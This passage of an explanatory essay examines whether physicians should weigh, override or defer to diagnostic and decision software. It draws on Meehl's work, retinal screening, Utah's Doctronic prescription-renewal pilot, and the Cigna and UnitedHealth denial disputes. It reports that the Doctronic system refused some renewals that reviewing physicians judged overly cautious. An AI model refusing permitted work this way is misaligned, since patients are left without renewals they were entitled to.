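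### Software as a second opinion

If physicians must give reasons for overruling software, they need to know when reasons are required and what sort of reason is good enough. One approach treats the output like a second opinion from a colleague. Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, ethicists at RWTH Aachen University, wrote about second opinions from diagnostic software and later developed the idea with Jan-Christoph Heilinger.

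Kempt and colleagues begin by asking why physician and software disagree, and describe three patients whom a physician is assessing for breast cancer with the software's help. For the first patient, the physician has miscopied the treatment history and plans a first treatment for someone who has already had one, so the software is right. For the second, the software malfunctions and misreads the images, reporting very advanced cancer in someone with no complaints, and the physician should reject the result. For the third, the physician sees no cancer and the software indicates an early stage. Neither has made an obvious error, and the physician can see how the software might have reached its result.

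Kempt and colleagues call only the third case a meaningful disagreement. It requires that the software's answer be reasonable on its face and that the physician can understand how the software reached it. An answer of "cancer" with no explanation would not qualify, just as we can't have a useful argument with a colleague who refuses to give reasons. They relax this standard somewhat for software that analyses features of a scan that no physician can see. A physician who deliberately orders such an analysis should expect surprising results and take them seriously.

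When the physician and the software meaningfully disagree, the physician still decides, and has what Kempt and colleagues call the "prerogative to be wrong". But the physician must consider the software's diagnosis and have adequate reasons for rejecting it. Being willing to take the blame is not enough. On this view, dismissing a reasonable result without a reason is as bad as dismissing a colleague's second opinion without one. The duty comes from the physician's moral responsibility to the patient, and doesn't imply that the software knows more.

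Kempt and colleagues don't list adequate reasons. The unrecorded diet would presumably count, and so would a scan of poor quality. "I have seen many of these" is harder to classify, because it may reflect real skill but nobody can check it on the spot.

If the physician and the software agree on a diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, and neither made an operating error, the physician remains responsible but, Kempt and colleagues suggest, deserves less blame. They compare two physicians who make the same wrong diagnosis and consider the one who consulted the software less to blame, because that physician used another perspective that was available.

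Agreement between a physician and a program is reassuring if their opinions are independent. Suppose each misses one cancer in ten. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same cancer only once in a hundred. If the physician adopts the program's answer, they always agree and still miss one in ten. Real cases probably fall in between, since a tumour that is hard for one to detect is often hard for the other.

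Kempt and colleagues worry that physicians will let the software diagnose first and adjust their own diagnosis to avoid a conflict, or will hesitate to propose a rare disease that the software hasn't suggested. Their rule about blame seems to make this worse, because a physician who follows wrong advice gets some relief from blame, while one who rejects correct advice has to defend the decision alone. For the second-opinion account to work, relief from blame should probably depend on the physician having formed an opinion before seeing the output.

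### Whether this is a labour dispute

A less flattering explanation for this view is that physicians are defending their jobs, and Van Cauwenberge and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. Several respondents said that software could never take over clinical reasoning but gave no clear reason why. One claimed to be a technological optimist in general, "but not when it comes to medicine", and did not explain the exception. Some would have refused full automation even if the software did everything well. One respondent was more comfortable with automating work she didn't do herself. A surgeon expected software to take over diagnosis and the choice of treatment but thought that automating surgery was "impossible".

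Van Cauwenberge and colleagues therefore suggest seeing the debate partly as a "modern labour dispute", like those that followed the arrival of robots in factories. Many physicians regard medicine as a vocation, so automation threatens their idea of themselves as well as their income, and the researchers think both concerns deserve serious attention. But physicians can have an interest in keeping a task whether or not patients benefit from having a physician do it.

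Göndöcs and Dörfler reached the opposite conclusion about motives. All 17 dermatologists they interviewed wanted the physician to make the final decision, and the researchers believe this was out of concern about life-and-death diagnoses rather than worry about jobs. The evidence is rather thin. The interviewer was the operational director of the clinic where 11 of the 17 worked. The researchers think this made them more candid, but it may have made them less so. None of the 17 had used AI in clinical practice, so none had seen it take over any of their work.

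A better reply is that the motive doesn't matter much. A patient who regards a serious bleed as twice as bad as the disease will get the wrong treatment if nobody asks about it, whether or not physicians are also worried about being replaced. A physician who can't give a reason in an interview may still have one. Experienced dermatologists often pick out suspicious moles by eye before using an instrument, and they may be unable to explain how. But this kind of skill has to be visible in their results, which researchers can compare with the software's.

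The reply works only for decisions in which the physician has something to add. The critical-care clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of decision support for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, distinguished decisions that guidelines and hospital policy largely settle from those that depend on the clinician's judgement. This distinction is more useful than the one between administrative and clinical work. When these clinicians first suspect sepsis, they start antibiotics and fluids almost by protocol, since delay is usually more dangerous than overtreatment. But experienced clinicians differ on how much fluid to give after that.

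Both are clinical decisions, but the argument for weighing an output applies mainly to the second. Even there, experts may disagree because they are responding to real differences between patients or because they have different habits. If the cause is habit, some of their patients are getting the wrong amount.

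## The view that some outputs should settle the case

A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, which experts often fail to do. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl found that formulas usually predicted at least as well as experts. This finding has persuaded some researchers that, for certain decisions, a physician who weighs the output against personal judgement will do worse than one who accepts it.

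### Meehl's comparison

Meehl separated gathering information about a person from combining it into a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert combines the information mentally. Statistical prediction uses a fixed rule, usually a formula or table based on past cases, so anyone who applies the rule to the same facts gets the same result. The facts can still come from people. In one early comparison, they were rather vague impressions that psychiatric staff had formed of their patients.

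Meehl found about 20 studies that had tested both methods, on questions such as whether a prisoner would stay out of jail on parole. The statistical method did at least as well in every study, although many of the formulas were far from the best available. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, concludes that this finding has held up very well.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, set two conditions for a fair comparison of clinical judgement with a formula. Both must use the same data, and the formula must be tested on new cases, because it will look good on the cases used to build it. One of their examples is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system that was then usually fatal. Three pathologists rated nine features of each patient's biopsy and judged the overall severity of the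 disease. Their overall judgements had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula fitted to their ratings of the nine features in the first 100 patients did predict survival in the other 93, though only modestly. The pathologists had recorded useful information about the biopsies but combined it poorly in their overall judgements.

The largest test is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and human behaviour, including medical diagnosis, psychiatric prognosis and performance at college or work. Statistical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinical prediction on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Clinicians' experience made little difference, and they did relatively worse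 when the data included an interview.

In roughly half of the studies, then, neither method was much better. The evidence supports the claim that a formula is seldom worse than an expert, but not the stronger claim that it is usually much better. The weaker claim still matters in practice because using a formula costs far less than an expert's time. Many of the studies come from psychology, and most measured accuracy in a way that treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which physicians rarely do.

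Meehl argued that acting on group frequencies produces fewer mistakes, in answer to the common objection that they give no information about the individual patient. If ten patients each have a 90% chance of recovering, a physician who predicts recovery for all of them will be wrong about once. A physician who tries to pick out the exception will do better only with evidence that identifies it.

### The broken-leg problem

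Sometimes a physician has evidence that the formula lacks, and Meehl supplied the best-known example. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg, we would abandon that estimate, but the formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data. An unrecorded diet that explains a patient's weight loss is a medical equivalent.

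Dawes, Faust and Meehl accept that facts such as a broken leg should override a formula, but they reply that people find too many such exceptions. The facts that lead clinicians to depart from a formula are often harder to verify and less conclusive than a broken leg.

The standard is demanding. When a prediction is simply yes or no, an override either corrects a wrong prediction or spoils a right one, so overriding improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases a clinician overrides. Suppose a formula is right for 800 of 1,000 patients. Ten of the 1,000 have a true broken leg, and the formula is wrong about nine of those. Overriding it for these ten gains eight correct predictions. The clinician also doubts the formula for 90 other patients, with some reason, since it is right for only 63 of them instead of the usual 72. Overriding it for these 90 corrects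 27 predictions and spoils 63, a loss of 36. The clinician ends up with 772 correct predictions, 28 fewer than the formula alone, despite spotting every broken leg and having reasonable doubts about the other 90 patients.

(If one kind of error is worse than the other, the dividing line moves away from one half, for the same reason that treatment thresholds do.)

Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe an experiment in which clinicians seem to have overridden good advice. The clinicians used the results of intelligence tests to identify patients with progressive brain damage. A statistical rule was right in 83% of new cases, experienced clinicians in 58% and inexperienced ones in 63%. When the clinicians also saw the rule's conclusion, the experienced group rose to 75% and the inexperienced group to 68%. Both groups would have done better by copying the rule. This was one small study of one kind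 of test, so it can't establish how often physicians today override good advice.

One solution is to write the known exceptions into the rule. For example, a protocol for blood-pressure drugs can send every pregnant patient to a physician. This works only for exceptions that somebody has anticipated and the software can detect.

### Giving whole cases to the system or the physician

Pranav Rajpurkar, who works on medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol of Scripps Research reach a similar conclusion from recent experience in radiology. In a 2025 editorial, they argue that hospitals should stop asking software and radiologists to judge the same images together. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).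 Some radiologists defer to the software too much, and others discount its correct findings. A hospital can therefore pay for both and get worse results than the better of the two would produce alone.

They propose three ways of dividing the work:

- AI first: the software does the opening part, such as gathering the relevant history from the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
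- Doctor first: the radiologist interprets the scan, and the software drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- Case allocation: the software handles some cases entirely, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

As described here, the first two approaches leave a radiologist interpreting every scan, so they fit the usual rule that physicians decide. Case allocation does not fit that rule, and Rajpurkar and Topol prefer it, according to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*. In the simplest form of case allocation, the software clears scans that look normal and passes the abnormal ones to a radiologist.

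This view then depends on whether the software can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* describes one approach that researchers at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested on mammograms. The software's answer stood when its estimated uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the remaining scans. The strategy found almost the same number of cancers as having two radiologists read every scan. But AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI model shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that it would have missed an early cancer in a 52-year-old woman because the software classed its wrong answer as certain. She was recalled because two radiologists disagreed about her scan, which nobody would have looked at under case allocation.

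Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to test each arrangement in pilot programmes first, and they don't claim that complete automation is best. An August 2026 article in Medical Economics goes further, arguing that AI alone could soon deliver better care than physicians, whether or not they use AI, and that physicians who oversee it might make care worse. Whether oversight makes care worse depends on how well physicians and software perform together, which researchers have measured many times, with mixed results.

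### Screening for diabetic eye disease

The longest-running example of software that settles a case is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. The disease often has no early symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, and many don't get them.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. A staff member at a family practice photographs both eyes. The software checks that the pictures are good enough and then gives one of two results, with no probability for the family doctor to weigh. Either the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or the result is negative and the patient should come back in 12 months.

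In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested software that detects diabetic retinopathy on 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. Measured against specialist grading of more detailed images, its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 91%. If 100 of every 1,000 people screened have retinopathy, the software will correctly refer 87 of them, miss 13 and refer about 81 others unnecessarily, so nearly half of its referrals will be wrong.

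An unnecessary referral does little harm, because it leads to an eye examination that people with diabetes are supposed to have anyway. The 13 missed patients are the greater worry, since they leave with a reassuring result and may not be examined for another year. Whether missing them is acceptable depends on how many patients would be examined without the AI test. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI examination at their clinic or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. At those rates, a test that misses 13% of cases will find far more disease than referral to a specialist, even if the specialist's examination is excellent.

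The FDA has since authorised competing systems, and US insurers have had a billing code for this kind of screening since 2021. Use grew slowly at first. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found only about 15,000 claims for the screening in a large national database up to mid-2023.

Retinal screening suits this approach well because it has three features that few clinical decisions combine. The question is narrow, specialists can check the answer against better images, and a positive result leads to another examination before anyone treats the patient.

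### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying the same approach with a decision that takes effect at once. In January 2026 it became the first US state to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system comes from Doctronic, a health technology company. State and federal laws don't otherwise let AI programs handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

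A patient using Doctronic's system chooses from a list of about 190 drugs for long-term conditions, answers some questions and pays $4. The system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed it. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic also left injectable drugs off the list. The system checks for drug interactions at every renewal and refers some requests to a clinician.

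Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) says that, for each group of medicines, physicians working for Doctronic must check 250 requests before the prescriptions go out and another 1,000 after they go out. The system then works alone and involves a clinician only if its own rules require it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the later checks differently, with a review of 10% of cases in the second phase and random sampling in the third. Either way, each group of medicines starts at Liu and Liu's level A2, where a physician approves every prescription, and moves to A3.

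Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months, when physicians had to approve every renewal. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. The system declined to renew in the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of these refusals overly cautious.

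The 97% figure deserves some caution. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and a renewal counted as appropriate if either of two physicians accepted it, which is an easier standard than approval by one. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidneys had begun to fail and the system never asked about it, the reviewers would have made the same mistake.

Critics of the pilot focus on the broken-leg problem. Some of the listed drugs, including levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, require blood tests to be used safely. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues note that public documents don't show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical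 licensing board, often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. The board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026, and the state's AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the AI office considered whether to require access to patients' health records. It compared the benefits of access with the information that prescribers across the US routinely have when they renew a drug. That is the right comparison, because a physician who approves refills between appointments may not open the record either. But learning how often physicians do open it and find a reason not to renew the drug would require a study of ordinary renewals.

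By the end of September the pilot had received 2,317 requests, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites. In 13 renewals, two reviewing physicians both disagreed with the AI on safety grounds, but an error rate can't be calculated without the number of renewals reviewed. Doctronic reports no adverse events, and in November the state was still checking the company's figures with the help of 10 volunteer clinicians. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Utah has meanwhile approved further pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

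So far the pilot shows that the system usually agrees with physicians who have the same information. It doesn't yet show that patients are as safe as they would be with their own physician, or that they take their medicines more reliably, which is the benefit Doctronic hopes for.

### The work left for physicians

eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that none of the physicians surveyed by the physician network Sermo said AI should manage routine clinical decisions without their oversight. But even when an output settles a case, physicians still write the rule and check how it performs.

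Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many refusals reviewers found overly cautious. Doing so reduces needless delays but increases unsafe renewals, and the right balance is different for a thyroid drug and a contraceptive. On this view, physicians should openly set the approval threshold for each type of drug, preferably physicians whose employer doesn't earn money from each renewal.

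Defining the exceptions is a clinical task too. A physician knows that a patient on a certain heart drug needs a potassium test, and can require the system to block a renewal if there is no recent result. Liu and Liu also want clinics to decide in advance when the software must lose its permission to act, for example if the feed of laboratory results fails. They propose an "autonomy safety case", a document that gives the evidence for each permission, gathered where the software runs, and lists the remaining risks.

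Audits can easily miss serious errors because such errors are rare. If physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. Reviewing 10% of 1,000 later renewals is even less informative. If one renewal in 200 is dangerous, a sample of 100 will include none of the dangerous ones about 60% of the time. The audit must also include cases that the software never referred to anyone, since those will usually include any missed cancer or unsafe renewal.

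### Changed populations and patients' values

A formula that did well on past patients may do badly on new ones. Suppose a condition becomes half as common and nothing else about the patients changes. A score that used to be well calibrated will now overstate risk, so patients with a stated risk of 10% may have an actual risk of little more than 5%. If the treatment threshold is 7%, the software will select all of these patients for treatment even though their actual risk is below the threshold.

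Physicians have the same problem, since their experience also comes from past patients, and they may be slower to notice it because few of them track their results. Someone who tracks a formula's results can compare predicted with observed frequencies and correct the formula for every patient at once. But this takes time, because outcomes such as a stroke or cancer may be years away. A physician who sees three strange cases in a week, or reads a new safety warning about a drug, can react the same day. Letting outputs settle cases is therefore safest where outcomes are known quickly and someone has the authority to switch the system off.

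The objection about values is harder to answer because Meehl's evidence doesn't address it. The studies compared predictions, and a better prediction of bleeding doesn't show how much a patient minds bleeding. Software could ask patients and adjust the threshold to their answers. But patients often form these preferences while talking through their options, so a questionnaire may record an opinion that a conversation would have changed.

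Cases could also be allocated by how much the result depends on the patient's values. In the earlier bleeding example, if every reasonable patient's threshold fell between 5% and 10%, software could settle the cases outside that range and send the rest to a physician, who would ask what the patient wants. By this standard, software could settle retinal screening cases, since hardly anyone with signs of eye disease would object to a further examination. It could usually settle routine renewals too, because the patient has asked for the drug, but not when the patient has been putting up with a side effect and would have mentioned it if asked.

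## The view that advice becomes a decision in practice

In retinal screening, software decides cases openly, under rules that physicians can read and criticise. Sceptics think that software often decides cases without anyone having agreed to let it. The physician still signs, and may believe the choice was free, but the result would have been the same without the signature. This happened when the surgeon wrote "not a candidate" for the heart-valve patient without weighing the 20% risk against the alternative.

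### Three routes from advice to decision

An output can sway a physician simply by coming first. People start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A physician who reads "pneumonia" at the top of a list may order a chest X-ray instead of the scan that would show a clot in the lung. The record then fills with evidence about pneumonia, and by the time the physician signs it, the advice looks well supported. Experiments on automation bias test how often people follow wrong advice.

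Organisations can get the same result from physicians who have no such bias. If a hospital allows two minutes for a case whose record takes ten minutes to read, the physician has to trust the output. Defaults matter too, since a physician may be able to accept a drafted order with one click but have to type an explanation to change it. Employers can also use the software to monitor clinicians who deviate from its advice. EY's *What does AI in healthcare mean for clinical judgement and expertise?* raises this risk, but it is a consultancy's opinion and presents no data.

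Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, interviewed Debby Day about such pressure at the insurer Cigna, where she had spent nearly 15 years as a physician reviewing requests that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. Day said the files increasingly contained mistakes. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of the newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day checked guidelines and medical records, cleared fewer cases than many colleagues and, by this account, was warned in late 2020 to work faster or risk dismissal. This is one former employee's side of a dispute, and the advice came from nurses, not software, but the same pressure would presumably affect a physician who reviews a program's output.

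A physician may also follow the software's advice to avoid blame. Suppose a physician thinks there is a 70% chance that the software is wrong about a patient. Following wrong advice brings one unit of blame, because most colleagues would have done the same. Overriding correct advice brings five, because the record shows that the physician dismissed a warning. The expected blame is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for following and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for overriding, so following the advice is safer for the physician even though the advice is probably wrong. Overriding is safer only if the physician is more than 83% sure that the software is wrong. The calculation works like a treatment threshold, except that the harms fall on the physician. These weights are invented, but researchers have used mock juries to study how people assign blame.

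### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in highly automated systems and press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technological system. An Observer column, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car. Each had limited control over the automation. According to the definition reproduced by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the human may end up with the blame "accidentally or intentionally".

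A physician who signs forty drafted prescriptions at the end of a shift could easily take the blame for a dangerous dose in one of them. The record would show that a physician approved it, but not that the hospital allowed twenty minutes for all forty, or that the developer knew the software sometimes misread kidney results. The physician isn't blameless, because they could have refused to sign unread drafts. But the hospital and the developer had more control over whether anyone would catch the error.

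Following software can still be the safe choice if physicians get some blame for following wrong advice but more for overriding correct advice.

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, makes a similar criticism of regulation. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm's output. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, such as noticing and correcting the algorithm's errors, and that the policies legitimise faulty tools anyway. Officials who would hesitate to adopt an inaccurate tool feel reassured because a person will check each result, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

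By this argument, requiring review can be worse than not requiring it, because the agency might otherwise have rejected the tool. This conclusion depends on the argument's first step, which will hold for some tasks and not others. Green writes about government, and a physician who can examine the patient has more to check an output against than an official who sees only a file.

### Cigna's one-second reviews

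Insurance reviewers are closer to the official with the file. In many US states, a physician must review a claim before an insurer can refuse payment on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna met this requirement for some common tests.

Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". When a physician bills for a test, software checks whether the patient's diagnosis code is on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for that test. If it is, Cigna pays. Otherwise, the claim goes to one of the company's medical directors. According to internal documents, these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at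 a time."

At that speed, the 300,000 reviews took about 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so PxDx made these denials worthwhile only because doctors hardly looked at them.

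Cigna calls the reporting a gross mischaracterisation. It says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims are paid automatically, and that medical directors review the rest. It adds that this review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that most patients owe nothing extra. Cigna also says that physicians can resubmit a claim with a different code, and that the system only matches codes and uses no algorithm or AI. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* adds that many insurers, including Medicare, have similar coverage rules.

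Cigna's answer is partly fair, and ProPublica's figures don't establish how many denials were wrong. But the 94% figure covers claims that no doctor needed to see, and the complaint is about the other 6%. The point about AI doesn't help Cigna much either, since a simple lookup table can decide a claim as completely as a neural network can.

A more careful review might not have helped every patient. ProPublica describes Nick van Terheyden, whose $350 blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor, who had apparently consulted the patient's records, upheld the refusal because they showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer finally found the test medically necessary seven months after it was done.

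Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge let their claims for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests) proceed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them. Three of the original plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Trial is set for 30 November 2027, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation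 and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which also mentions a parallel class action in Connecticut.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, involves patients who were still receiving care. Many older Americans have Medicare Advantage, a privately run alternative to public Medicare. When they go to a nursing home to recover from an injury or operation, the insurer decides how long to keep paying. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated these decisions in 2023 for the health news site STAT, in a series that the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces.

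NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, uses software called nH Predict to predict a patient's length of stay. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities, and the software compares the patient with six million earlier patients in its database. The case manager then follows the patient's recovery and recommends either more days or an end to payment. A physician employed by NaviHealth makes the final decision, so by the authority test the prediction is clearly an input.

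NaviHealth set its case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. Under the 1% target, if the predictions for ten patients added up to 100 days, those patients could stay for a total of 101 days. Former case managers told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. This pressure acts before the physician sees the case, so if a case manager stops asking for extra days, the physician has no disagreement to resolve.

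Physician reviewers overruled some staff who recommended longer stays for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor conceded that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

A training document told case managers how to answer a nursing home that objected to a discharge: "Why would this patient be any different?" Meehl asks roughly the same question of clinicians who want to depart from a formula. It is often a good question, but it works badly here. The biostatistician Ruth Etzioni points out that the prediction is based on an average, so patients sicker than average may lose payment too early. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, adds that earlier patients' stays depended partly on what they could afford. The software therefore predicts when similar patients left, which is not necessarily when they were ready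 to leave.

Dolores Millam broke her leg, and her doctor ordered her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a couple of days after that period ended, when staff still had to move her with a hoist. She stayed for nearly three months, which cost almost $40,000, and a judge later ruled that the insurer should pay in full.

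UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to refuse care. It says the tool is a guide for families and caregivers, that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that the 1% target is one of several performance measures. Its Optum division says the resulting lawsuit "has no merit", according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

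That lawsuit began in Minnesota in November 2023. The surviving claims are about a promise in UnitedHealth's coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to disclose documents on staff incentives and on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, but not the tool's source code (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth calls the idea that the tool makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise", and the court left that question for later.

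The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict. The increase fits the sceptics' account but doesn't show how much the software contributed, because the company also changed how it managed these claims.

In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence that limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. In their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs oppose the request as too late. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives them until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class and sets a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar class action, according to *No, the UnitedHealth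 AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026).

### What the sceptics want changed

Critics of these insurers agree that the signature isn't enough, and some want a stronger review. Since 2024, Medicare's regulator has required insurers to consider each patient's circumstances, and it told Ross and Herman that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending care. A clinician must reassess the patient first. California has since passed its own law on insurers' use of AI. But at Cigna's prices, a real review of every small claim would probably lead the insurer to go back to paying most of them.

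Others want to move responsibility to those who control the conditions of review, including developers, hospitals and insurers. Elish's analysis and the EU's SCHUFA ruling on credit scores both tend to support this approach. Green proposes that government agencies justify an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then submit that justification to public review. A hospital could follow the same principle by testing whether its physicians catch a tool's errors before it counts their signatures as a safeguard. Moving responsibility helps patients only if it changes what institutions do, because establishing who is liable does little for a patient who has already been sent home too early.

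A third group would bar certain uses. Green's proposal implies barring the use of any tool whose oversight can't pass the test. Toby Edelman, an attorney at the Center for Medicare Advocacy, argues that building nH Predict into performance goals violates a 1987 ruling that entitles nursing-home patients to an individual assessment. If Edelman is right, giving reviewers more time wouldn't make those goals lawful.

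### Whether a better review would work

Defenders of physician review can reply that these cases show bad management, and that nobody should expect much from a one-second review. Several former NaviHealth employees support this reply. They found the algorithm helpful and blamed the way managers applied it after UnitedHealth bought the company. Unlike treating physicians, insurance reviewers also don't examine the patient, and they work for the company that pays. The cases show that a review can become a formality, but not how often this happens in clinics.

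Defenders of the reply, however, need to say what a well-organised review would achieve. Otherwise, they could dismiss every failed review as badly organised.

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to Potter. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than the rest, so the 90% can't serve as an error rate for the denials that nobody appealed. To estimate that rate, independent physicians would have to examine a random sample of those denials.

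The share of outputs that reviewers override is no better a measure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 denials are wrong, and two groups of reviewers each override 100 denials, or 10%. A group that chose at random would correct about 10 of the wrong denials and overturn 90 correct ones. A group that understood the cases might correct 70 and overturn 30 correct ones.

A better test would mix cases with known errors into reviewers' ordinary work and vary the conditions of review. If reviewers catch most of the errors once they have the full file, enough time and no targets, the original review was badly organised. If they still accept most of the wrong outputs, the sceptics are right that the advice is in effect deciding the case, and reorganising the work won't fix that.

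The same experiment could separate the three routes. If the cause is organisational, extra time should help most. If it is anchoring, reviewers should do better when they record an opinion before seeing the output. If it is self-protection, they should override more of the wrong outputs when they know that nobody will trace the decision back to them.

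## Do clinicians notice when the advice is wrong?

A physician's review protects patients only if the physician notices the errors. To test whether physicians notice, researchers have mostly given clinicians cases with advice known to be wrong, and the clinicians often follow it. The rate varies widely between studies, partly because researchers count different things.

### The early experiments

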